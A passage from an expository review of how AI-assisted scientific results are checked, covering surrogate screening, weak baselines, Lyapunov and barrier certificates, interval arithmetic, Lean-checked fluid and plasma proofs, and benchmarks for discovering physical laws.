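A simple reply to Ding and colleagues is that a surrogate used only for screening, like the quick first test in AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade, can discard a good design but cannot cause a false discovery. This holds as long as every accepted design passes the full check and its reported score comes from that check, but sometimes the full check is unavailable. On *ShapeBench*'s car task, the searches produced cars with very low predicted drag and an unrealistic, drooping rear. Fazliani and colleagues could not test these cars in simulation because the original data came from software under a restricted licence.

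Screening can raise the share of accepted designs that are wrong, even though it cannot raise their number. Suppose a flaw in the solver would make it accept five wrong designs along with ten right ones. A surrogate trained on that solver may have learned the same flaw. If the surrogate's top 100 designs include all five wrong ones but only two of the right ones, 71% of the designs the solver accepts will be wrong, compared with 33% without screening.

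More often, the search probably finds less than it could. If the surrogate overrates 1% of 100,000 designs so much that these 1,000 bad designs rank above every good one, simulating the top 100 will find no good designs. The loss was smaller in experiments by Lei and colleagues, where correcting only the top four designs in each generation lowered the lift-to-drag ratio on the Mars task by about 4%.

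Missed designs are also hard to count. Researchers could simulate 100 of the rejected designs at random, but even if none were good, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the rejected designs are good, which could still mean nearly 3,000 designs. A sample of this size can reveal a surrogate that fails often, but it can't rule out rare misses.

### Weak baselines

A surrogate is worth using as a screen only if it is faster than a solver of the same accuracy. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 82 papers, available by April 2023, that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning beat the standard solver, and 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

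They judged each comparison by two rules. The two methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, because any solver becomes faster on a coarser grid. The standard solver must also be efficient for the equation being solved. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the standard solver won seven. For the most cited paper, the speedup fell from up to a thousandfold to sevenfold. In another case, a method that had seemed 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower.

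McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave out negative results. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% reported it in the abstract. Of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are generally slower than standard solvers at this task, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract. The count of weak baselines excluded such networks, as well as weather models and Darcy flow, so the 79% doesn't describe all surrogates. It also concerns speed, and doesn't directly measure how often a surrogate accepts a bad design. But a coarse solver that is as fast and accurate as the surrogate is the better screen, because researchers can estimate its error by refining the grid.

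### Counting the cost of training

Since that review, some researchers have begun to include the cost of making a surrogate. Huang and colleagues build on a suggestion by McGreivy and Hakim and calculate how many times someone must use a surrogate before it saves any computing:

N = (cost of the training data + cost of training) / (cost of one solver run − cost of one surrogate run)

They apply this to an example from the original FNO paper, in which a run took 0.005 seconds with the surrogate and 2.2 seconds with the solver, a 440-fold difference. Producing the data and training the network took about 12 hours, so the surrogate saved time only after roughly 20,000 runs. The application needed 30,000 runs, which took about 12 hours with the surrogate, including data production and training, and 18 hours with the solver, an overall speedup of about 1.5.

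Huang and colleagues also timed an FNO against a good solver on the Darcy flow problem. With 1,000 training examples and an error below 1%, the FNO began to save time overall after about 31,000 runs on a 64 × 64 grid and 920,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. It needed more runs on the finer grid because its error depended mainly on the number of training examples, so a solver could match that error on a coarse grid while the FNO had to process the fine one. The comparison favored the FNO, which ran on a graphics processor while the solver used a single processor core.

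Shared benchmarks have also made it easier to compare methods, but their results differ. Huang and colleagues report that the FNO beat U-Net, a rival network, on every task in one benchmark, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still uses weak baselines as its main warning about exaggerated claims. Neither review repeats McGreivy and Hakim's count on newer papers, so it is unclear whether weak baselines have become less common.

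A surrogate suits the 100,000 wing designs well because each simulation takes an hour. If the surrogate needs 1,000 simulations as training data, the total rises from 128 hours to 1,128, plus the time to train the network. That is slightly more than 1% of the time needed to simulate every design. Ten rounds of retraining with 100 new simulations each would raise it to about 2%.

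## Proofs and certificates for continuous systems

Solvers, surrogates and conservation tests examine finitely many cases, while a continuous system has infinitely many states and moments in time. Exact checks are still possible for some continuous problems, including the autocorrelation inequality discussed earlier. They are also possible for many differential equations, because a short argument can cover infinitely many trajectories at once.

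### A certificate worked in full

Take the system

dx/dt = −x − y²,  dy/dt = −y + xy

and the claim that every trajectory tends to the origin, wherever it starts. A solver could follow a thousand trajectories and support the claim without proving it. Instead, let V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Along any trajectory,

dV/dt = 2x(−x − y²) + 2y(−y + xy)
= −2x² − 2xy² − 2y² + 2xy²
= −2(x² + y²)

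The two terms in xy² cancel, so dV/dt = −2V, and V shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). A trajectory that starts at (3, 4), five units from the origin, is 5e^(−10) or about 0.0002 units away at t = 10. The same argument proves the claim for every starting point, without requiring a solution to the equations.

V is a *certificate*, extra data supplied with a claim so that a simple procedure can rigorously confirm the claim. Here the procedure multiplies out polynomials with whole-number coefficients and needs no grid, time steps or rounding.

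The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced this method in 1892. A *Lyapunov function* for a system that rests at the origin is a smooth function V that meets these conditions:

- V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit far from the origin.
- dV/dt is negative everywhere except at the origin.

If such a function exists, every trajectory tends to the origin. No general method exists for finding one, and a reasonable guess can fail. With V = x² + 4y², the same system gives dV/dt = −2x² − 8y² + 6xy², which is +8 at the point (2, 2). A checker would have to reject this candidate, although the system is stable. Failure to find a Lyapunov function is therefore only weak evidence that a system is unstable.

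A *barrier certificate* proves that a system never reaches a dangerous state. It is a function B that is negative or zero at every permitted starting state and positive at every dangerous state, with dB/dt negative wherever B = 0. B then never becomes positive along a trajectory that starts where B is negative or zero. Suppose the system above always starts within one unit of the origin, and x ≥ 2 is dangerous. The function B = x² + y² − 2 is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 at every dangerous state. On the circle where B = 0, dB/dt is −4, so the system never reaches x ≥ 2.

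### Sums of squares

For harder systems, the terms don't cancel so conveniently, and the checker has to confirm that some polynomial is never negative. This is difficult in general, but it becomes easy if the polynomial comes with a way to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

2x² + 2xy + 5y² = (x + 2y)² + (x − y)²

A square is never negative, so multiplying out the right-hand side and checking that it matches the left proves that the left-hand side is never negative either. Standard optimisation programs can search for the squares and a polynomial V at the same time. The programs work with decimals, so a strict proof needs a final step that replaces them with exact fractions, as with AlphaEvolve's weights for matrix multiplication.

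This method can miss stable systems. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that this is true of

dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works for it, since

dV/dt = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²] / (1 + x²)

The proof is as easy to check as the earlier one, but a program that tries only polynomials will never find it. A language model could help here, because it can propose formulas of any form for a separate checker to verify.

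### Interval arithmetic

When a claim involves sines, logarithms or numerical solutions, a checker can often use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. After each operation, the computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding can widen the range but never exclude the true value.

Suppose the claim is that f(x) = x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Evaluating it once on the whole interval gives

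[0, 1] − [0, 1] + 0.3 = [−0.7, 1.3]

which settles nothing. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two appearances of x as if they could take different values. On a piece from a to b, the lower end is a² − b + 0.3. If the checker cuts the interval into 25 pieces of width 0.04, the lower end is at least 0.01 on every piece, which proves the claim at all points, including those between the cuts. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables, though. At 25 pieces per variable, a problem with six variables needs about 244 million boxes.

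The same idea applies to trajectories. A rigorous solver computes a small box that is certain to contain the true state and enlarges it at each step to cover the errors. In a chaotic system the box soon becomes too large to be useful, and Warwick Tucker had to avoid this problem to prove that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor. Tucker took a region in the plane z = 27 that trajectories cross repeatedly and cut it into small rectangles. A program followed each rectangle only until it returned to the plane, before the errors could grow too large. It confirmed that every rectangle landed back inside the region and that nearby trajectories moved apart in a controlled way. Since each return starts another circuit under the same conditions, the conclusion holds for all time. Trajectories near the origin can take arbitrarily long to pass it, so Tucker used hand-derived formulas there.

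Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou applied similar tools to a fluid in 2022. They studied the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and asked whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* says their result resolved a longstanding open problem. According to a talk abstract from the University of Cambridge, they proved blow-up for flows with an axis of symmetry and a solid boundary. They rescaled the equations so that the collapsing flow looked like a nearly fixed shape, which they computed numerically. They also had to prove that the shape was stable, because a small residual was not enough to prove blow-up. They controlled most of this stability problem with estimates worked out by hand, and the remaining, finite part with a computer-assisted proof.

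### What no algorithm can decide

These methods cannot settle every question, because some are undecidable. In *Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore showed that a system with as few as three degrees of freedom, such as a particle moving in a three-dimensional force field, can imitate any computer program. The digits of the particle's position can act as the computer's memory. For example, multiplying 0.3141 by 10 and dropping the whole part gives 0.141, which shifts the memory by one place. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region then depends on whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. This limit remains even if the starting point is known exactly, unlike the unpredictability caused by chaos.

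Moore's theorem rules out a method that works for every system and every starting point. One can still prove a fact about a particular system, as in the first example. The same kind of limit applies to computer programs, which were the subject of Turing's original result.

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved a positive result in *Delta-decidability over the reals* (2012). Their algorithm takes a statement about real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range, together with a margin δ greater than zero. It returns one of two answers:

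- The statement is true.
- A stricter version of the statement, with every inequality tightened by δ, is false.

For example, suppose the claim is that f is positive between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01. The stricter version is that f is greater than 0.01 there. For x² − x + 0.3, whose lowest value is 0.05, the stricter version is true, so the algorithm must answer that the claim is true. If the lowest value were 0.005, the claim would be true and the stricter version false, so the algorithm could report either fact. The statement can use any functions that a computer can approximate to any required accuracy. These include the solutions of ordinary differential equations under standard conditions, so the result covers questions about trajectories over a limited time.

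A checker that accepts a candidate only on the first answer is sound, but it may reject a correct candidate that holds by a narrow margin. This is a problem for Lyapunov functions because V and dV/dt both shrink to zero at the origin, leaving no margin there. Checkers usually exclude a small region around the origin or handle it with a separate argument. The theorem also does not cover how long the calculation takes, which can be far too long with many variables.

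### Language models that look for Lyapunov functions

Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find Lyapunov functions. Their paper *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) avoids the shortage of solved examples by working backwards: choose V first, then build a system that it certifies. The worked example shows how this can be done. With V = x² + y², the direction (−x, −y) points straight downhill, and (−y, x) runs along the circles on which V is constant. Moving along a circle never changes V, so any multiple of (−y, x) is harmless. Adding y times that direction gives

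(−x, −y) + y(−y, x) = (−x − y², −y + xy)

which is the original system. A million such pairs cost little to make, although someone who sees only the finished system may find V hard to guess.

The transformers solved almost all the held-out problems of this kind. Randomly generated systems are a better test because nobody built them around a known answer. The best models found a valid function for about 10–13% of these, and a standard sum-of-squares program found one for about 1% of the polynomial ones. Some of the random systems may be unstable, so even a perfect method might not reach 100%. The team checked the proposed functions with sum-of-squares programs and with solvers such as dReal, which is based on the work of Gao and colleagues.

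Even a 10% success rate is useful with a sound checker, since the failures cost only some computing.

In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (2025), Zou, Feng and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a transformer from scratch on the system at hand. The transformer proposes formulas, a second program looks for points where they fail, and the result feeds back into training. This loop resembles FunSearch's, except that the model itself changes. The method found Lyapunov functions for systems with up to ten variables. These are local certificates, which guarantee stability only for trajectories that start within a certain region.

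### Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations

The hardest test so far of exact checking for continuous systems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. Viscosity smooths out differences in velocity, and for decades nobody knew whether it always prevents blow-up in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Proving any one of the four claims in the official statement settles the problem. Claims A and B assert smoothness, and C and D assert breakdown.

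OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. Its main theorem states that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a fluid at rest into a motion with these properties:

- The velocity and pressure are smooth at every moment before t = 1.
- The fluid moves only within a fixed bounded region.
- Its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.
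- Its greatest speed grows without limit as t approaches 1.

As with a manufactured solution, one can pick any flow of constant density and use its residual as the force. But the theorem requires a smooth force, and for most flows that blow up, the residual blows up too. The large terms in the equation have to cancel so precisely that the residual is smooth even at the moment of blow-up.

The flow is a vortex that shrinks towards a point. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the vortex's radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2) and its length to τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 0.01. Its rotating speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). When the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the vortex becomes 100 times narrower and its rotating speed rises by a factor of at least 100, but its energy falls by a factor of at least 75 because much less fluid is moving.

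The residual would still become infinite where this core joins the slower fluid around it. The proof adds rings of small oscillating pulses there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes it grow before viscosity damps it. The pulses move just enough momentum to cancel the infinite part of the residual. Further corrections remove the rest.

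OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The company had asked some groups to prove smoothness and others to prove breakdown, and passed useful ideas between them. The model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, which checked it. Scientific American wrote that this check "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

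Lean confirmed a finished proof, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it scored candidates along the way, so this was not a search of the FunSearch kind. The problem had no obvious graded score, and FunSearch's developers gave the lack of such a score as their reason for leaving formal proofs out of its scope. Even so, a sound checker was available for a question about fluids.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted whether the result met the formal criteria, because the fluid has a force acting on it, but claims C and D in the official problem statement allow a smooth force. Many people care more about a fluid with no external force, which is a better objection to the result.

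Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic answered that question on 20 November 2026, with a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can occur without an outside force. Terence Tao discusses the proof in the blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Without a force, the residual must be exactly zero, because there is no force term to absorb even a smooth error. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu also proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, a problem for which OpenAI had announced its own solution in September. Both of the November proofs have versions that a computer can check.

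### A conjecture about fusion devices

A fusion device holds a hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, in place with magnetic fields. In the simplest model of a plasma at rest, the magnetic force balances the pressure:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p,  ∇·B = 0

where B is the magnetic field and p the pressure. Engineers want the surfaces of equal pressure to be nested like the layers of an onion, but each in the shape of a ring, with the highest pressure in the middle. This is possible in a device that looks the same from every side, such as an ideal tokamak. Stellarators, another type of device, have twisted shapes. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad thought it "very unlikely" that smooth solutions of this kind exist in general without such a symmetry.

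In October 2026, *It's over, AI won* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had helped to overturn this 59-year-old conjecture within hours. The report is almost certainly based on *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026), which describes work with the same model and gives the same timescale. That paper extends formulas that Matt Landreman, one of its authors, had published in September. Another team had already disproved the conjecture before this paper appeared.

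That team was Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*. They started from a known solution in a straight cylinder whose elliptical cross-section turns back and forth along its length. They proved that, for every sufficiently large N, this solution can be bent into a closed ring made of N identical pieces. The ring looks the same after a turn of one Nth of a circle and has no other symmetry. The mathematicians supplied a detailed plan and guided several GPT and Claude models, which filled in technical details and wrote the Lean proof.

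The proof establishes that these solutions exist but gives no complete formula for them. Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, gives explicit formulas, found with GPT-6 Astra Pro. The idea behind one family is simple enough to follow. In a certain symmetrical solution that physicists have known since the 1960s, each magnetic field line moves like a weight on springs. If ζ measures progress along the line, then

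d²x/dζ² = −x,  d²y/dζ² = −y,  d²z/dζ² = −4z

Stretching the whole picture by one factor in the x direction and another in the y direction leaves these equations unchanged, because each contains only one coordinate. The stretched field therefore still balances a pressure, namely

p = constant − (x² + y² + 4z² + |B|²)/2

but it no longer looks the same from every side. The central line of the ring now rises and falls twice on its way round, like the edge of a saddle.

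Anyone can check such a formula by differentiating it and substituting it into the equations, by hand or with computer algebra software. Like the Lyapunov function, it is hard to find but easy to verify. Landreman confirmed the equations by hand and compared the formulas with the output of numerical programs.

Landreman's solutions look the same after a half turn about a horizontal axis, a property called *stellarator symmetry*, and the paper listed solutions without it as an open problem. Issan and colleagues gave Gemini 4 agents the paper and its open questions. Promising candidates appeared within hours, and the team derived every formula again and checked it with algebra software. Other papers followed in November:

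| Work | What it adds | How its authors describe the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues | First counterexamples, without complete formulas | By hand and in Lean |
| Landreman | Explicit formulas | By hand, with numerical comparisons |
| Issan and colleagues | Explicit formulas without stellarator symmetry | New derivations and algebra software |
| *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) | Any number of repeated sections, found with Gemini 4 agents | Algebra software, reviewed by the authors |

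*An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) presents a solution with no symmetry. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) constructs solutions in rings tied into any knot.

Developers can use the explicit formulas to verify their code. A manufactured solution normally requires an artificial forcing term, but these formulas satisfy the original equations, so developers can run their programs unchanged. The solutions without stellarator symmetry are especially useful. Many programs assume this symmetry to halve the number of unknowns, and developers had no exact solutions for testing the code that handles the other half.

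### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, and with differential equations, small details can make a statement meaningless. For example, Lean's mathematical library sets a derivative to zero wherever it does not exist. A magnetic field and a pressure that have no derivatives anywhere would therefore formally satisfy the plasma equations above, because every term would be zero. To exclude such solutions, the formal statement must include smoothness as a separate condition.

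Gómez-Serrano and colleagues do require it, on an open region around the whole ring, and a section of their paper compares the formal definitions with the ordinary ones. One file contains the theorem and every definition it needs beyond Lean's standard library, so a reader can study that file to see what they proved and leave checking the proof to Lean. Their definitions also rule out other ways of satisfying the theorem vacuously. For example, a pressure surface with no points meets any condition imposed on each of its points, so they separately require a surface to be non-empty before calling it a ring.

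A formal statement can also be exact and still differ from what people originally meant. Grad first stated his conjecture in words, and in 1985 restated it as a claim that certain smoothly varying families of solutions do not exist. Mathematicians now use a version that Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg gave in 2021. In the first counterexamples, the magnetic field is zero along the central line and every field line closes after going round the ring the short way. The modern wording allows such fields, but they are of little use for confining a plasma. Before these results, Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg had proposed a narrower conjecture, which would require field lines on almost every surface to wander over the whole surface without closing. Landreman's other family of solutions seems to address the objection about closed field lines too, since the twist of its field lines varies from surface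 to surface and many of them never close.

### From the equations to the fluid

None of these proofs shows that a real fluid or plasma obeys the equations, which requires validation. OpenAI points out that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the blow-up in the Navier–Stokes result marks a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid. The assumption of constant density would fail long before the speed became infinite, since engineers normally stop treating air as incompressible at about a third of the speed of sound. The theorem also proves only that a suitable force exists, and it leaves open whether the blow-up would survive a small change in that force.

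The plasma solutions have similar limits. They show that a smooth, twisted equilibrium is possible in a perfectly conducting plasma, but a real plasma conducts imperfectly, and an equilibrium can be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance grows.

A certificate can allow for some error in the equations, however. Suppose the system at the start of this section also receives unknown pushes, which add a velocity of at most 1 in any direction and may change from moment to moment. At a distance r from the origin,

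dV/dt ≤ −2r² + 2r

On the barrier circle, where r = √2, the right-hand side is about −1.17, so the trajectory still cannot cross it. The same barrier therefore proves safety for every system whose equations differ from the original ones by at most 1. The guarantee applies to the real device even if its exact equations are unknown, as long as they fall within this bound, which has to be checked by measurement.

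## Testing proposed laws against data and experiment

Proofs and numerical tests take the equations as given. When a language model proposes a new law of nature, the equations themselves need checking, and a checker can only compare their predictions with data. Any dataset is finite and noisy, so many laws can fit it.

### Two forces that look alike

Suppose two objects attract each other, and a language model proposes two laws for how the force depends on the distance r between them:

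F₁ = 1/r²,  F₂ = e^(−r/100)/r²

The second force is e^(−r/100) times the first. Between r = 1 and r = 2 this factor falls from 0.990 to 0.980, so the laws differ by only 1–2%. If each measurement has an error of about 5%, a few dozen points in this range fit both laws equally well.

Taking more measurements helps only slowly. Researchers seldom know the strength of a force in advance, so they fit a constant multiplier to each law. Multiplying the first law by 0.985 removes most of the difference, leaving a gap of at most about 0.5%. Detecting this gap at three standard errors would take about 2,700 measurements spread evenly over the range.

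At r = 200, the second force is only 0.14 times the first, so one measurement with a 5% error would be enough to distinguish them. But even the first force is 40,000 times weaker there than at r = 1, and an instrument that is accurate to 5% at close range might not detect either force.

A law is *identifiable* from a set of experiments if no rival law predicts the same results for all of them. The two forces are identifiable in principle, given enough data or a wide enough range. In other cases, no amount of data of the same kind is enough. For example, the orbits of the planets depend on the gravitational constant multiplied by the mass of the Sun, so orbital data can determine only the product. Separating the two factors takes an experiment with known masses, such as Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurement of the pull between lead balls.

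Many searches for laws still use goodness of fit as their score. In *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose formulas for how a material responds when it is deformed. A simulator then adjusted the constants in each formula until the simulated motion matched a recorded motion as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch was the score. They also ran FunSearch on the same four tasks with the same number of proposals. FunSearch's best mismatch ranged from 83 to 872, while theirs never exceeded 0.21. Without the step that fits the constants, their own mismatch rose to between 68 and 517. FunSearch therefore did badly on this continuous problem mainly because the model had to guess the constants, not because the score was unreliable. However, the score cannot distinguish between two laws that produce the same recorded motion.

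### Data from outside the observed range

A formula with ten adjustable constants can fit ten data points exactly and still be useless between them. Held-out data expose this failure. But if researchers pick the held-out points at random from the same range as the rest, both forces in the example above will pass. A harder test uses data from outside the range used in the search.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 239 equation-finding problems, includes tests outside the range of the observed data. Every method tested made larger errors there, especially in chemistry and biology. The methods that found the right formula more often also tended to make smaller errors there. Accuracy outside the observed range is therefore a reasonable stand-in for correctness when nobody knows the true formula, as long as data from the new range exist.

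*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies tests of this kind to real scientific data. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines. In some problems, the test data come from a new range, a later time or different conditions. Other problems leave out whole groups. In one, a model is given data on how 11 crystals bend light of different colours and has to find a formula that also works for three others. The checker may use some of the data on each new crystal to fit that crystal's constants, but the form of the law has to stay the same.

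The checker gives each formula one score for its fit to the test data and another for scientific validity. To score validity, a language model runs the formula and inspects its code to see whether it meets requirements drawn from the scientific literature. On a nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula failed the validity check. It contained a resonance peak, a bump in the curve that physicists would read as a sign of a short-lived state, but no such state exists.

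Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem. The model with the better fit also had the higher validity in only 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, counting ties in validity as half, where chance would give 50%. Even when the difference in fit was large, the figure rose only to 66.4%. The validity score is also limited, since the literature may omit some requirements that matter.

On average, GPT-6's formulas fit the data about as well as the best published ones. On the 46 problems where no model could recite the published formula from memory, GPT-6's formula fit clearly better 59% of the time. This is useful to an engineer who needs a better empirical formula, whether or not the formula describes the mechanism.

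### Experiments that separate rivals

Scientists who can run new experiments can look for a situation in which the rival laws predict different results, instead of waiting for data that happen to be informative.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, describe an example from LongChang, their set of simulated rooms with altered physics. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball change colour when they collide, and change back when they collide again. Two laws explain these changes equally well. Either the balls exchange colours, or each ball flips from red to blue or from blue to red. Repeating the same collision would not distinguish the laws, because both predict the same result. GPT-6-Astra instead made two red balls collide. If colours flip, both should turn blue, and if the balls exchange colours, both should stay red. They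 stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) automated this choice. A language model proposes up to five laws, and an ordinary program evaluates them on 2,048 possible inputs, then takes measurements where their predictions disagree most. After a few rounds, the model receives all the measurements in a fresh prompt and writes the final law. With GPT-4.1, an older model, this took an average of 8.9 measurements per problem, compared with 43.0 for an agent that chose its own experiments. The average prediction error fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

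Yet a version that picked inputs at random did nearly as well. With GPT-4.1 it found 11 of 24 laws, one more than each of the two versions that looked for disagreement, although its average prediction error was somewhat larger. The savings may have come mostly from other parts of the procedure, which limited the size of each batch and gave the model automatic estimates of how the output depended on each input. The method also can only distinguish between laws that somebody has proposed. If all five proposals leave out the same dependence, they agree where they are all wrong, and only a lucky measurement would reveal the error.

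### Worlds with a hidden law

In real science, nobody can look up the true law to check whether a model has found it. Researchers who want to measure how well models discover laws therefore build problems around a law that they know and the model does not. They have to prevent the model from recalling a published formula. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of the variables, with no data, it reproduced the published formula for 44.1% of their problems.

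Shojaee and colleagues used two methods to prevent this. For 111 problems, they took a known physics equation and solved it for a different variable, so the answer has an unfamiliar form. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might contain the term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration and k and β are constants. The model receives a fixed table of data for each problem.

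*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters the laws themselves and lets the model choose its experiments. For example, gravity might weaken as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The benchmark has 108 altered laws, made from 12 real ones, and places each in three settings. In the simplest, the model sets the inputs and reads the law's output directly. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, such as the motion of an orbiting body, and the model has to work back to it using other equations it is given.

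*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds that differ more from our own, including some with invisible particles, extra dimensions, or forces that change over time. The model places test particles, chooses when to observe them, and receives their positions with 5% noise. It then submits a program that predicts the motion, along with a written explanation. The submission passes only if the program's error on new particles is below 10% of the natural variation in their paths and a language model grader gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written rubric.

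LongChang goes further and gives the model no task. The model can push, throw and carry objects in a three-dimensional room, and build instruments such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, but nobody tells it that a law has been altered. A discovery counts only if the model's report states the altered law correctly, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and the model's recorded experiments support every claim.

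| Source | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | LLM-SRBench, equations in unfamiliar form | 31.5%, with GPT-4o mini |
| Zheng and colleagues | NewtonBench, all settings | 75.9%, by GPT-5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | NewtonBench, hardest laws in the most complex systems | 40.3%, by GPT-5 |
| Wiemann and colleagues | DiscoverPhysics | 26.4% in one attempt and 50% in five, by Claude Opus 4.7 |
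| Huang and colleagues | SciLaws-Bench, simulated variants of published laws | 42%, by GPT-6 |
| Yang and colleagues | LongChang | 16.7%, by GPT-6-Astra |

The models in the first three rows are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The scores also can't be compared across rows, because each test defines success differently.

In several of these tests, the models' predictive accuracy did not match their understanding. Of the eleven models on DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with about a fifth of the error of Claude Opus 4.7. Yet it passed only 36.4% of the worlds in five attempts, while Claude passed 50%. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. The two models' average scores for explanation were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.61, so the evidence that they differ in understanding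 comes mostly from the pass rates. On SciLaws-Bench, all fourteen models recovered the published part of a law about how light fades as it passes through a substance, but none found the term the researchers had added.

Noise also affects the two abilities differently. On NewtonBench, errors as small as 0.0001 reduced the share of laws that GPT-5 mini recovered by 12–16%, while the accuracy of its predictions hardly changed. One would expect this from the two forces above, because noise lets more wrong laws fit the data, and these laws still predict well within the observed range.

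The other eleven models made no discoveries on LongChang, but the test is so strict that a model can score zero even after correctly stating some or all of the altered law. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the test of evidence. GPT-6-Astra's evidence supported its claims in 97.6% of its runs, but it usually stopped before it had the whole law. One of its reports correctly found that certain red balls attracted each other, but did not establish how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

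### Failure with a simulator at hand

On NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics and LongChang, a model could test any law it proposed by running another experiment, and the simulator always followed the hidden law. The model could therefore reject most wrong laws quickly, although successful predictions could not prove a law right. Nägele and Marquardt (2025) point out in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* that the same test works in a real laboratory, because new data can check a theory even if nobody knows the true one.

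Their own agent, SciExplorer, used GPT-5 Pro to find the equations of motion of simulated mechanical systems, with five attempts at each. For all but two systems, at least one attempt found the right equations, so comparing the five with fresh data would have identified a correct answer. Each attempt took between a few minutes and an hour and a half, most of it spent waiting for the language model rather than running simulations.

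Models often failed for reasons other than a missing test. In one world of DiscoverPhysics, the force between particles reverses direction at regular intervals. A model that failed there had not observed the particles at enough different times to detect the reversals. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation of this sort. In a room on LongChang, a hidden force drives a red ball northward, but the ball stops and then starts again. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned test to investigate and found that any push or throw in the room pauses the force for ten units of time. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference to GPT-6-Astra, which stopped after about 40 either way. Telling it to look for an altered law and giving it a clue raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6%.

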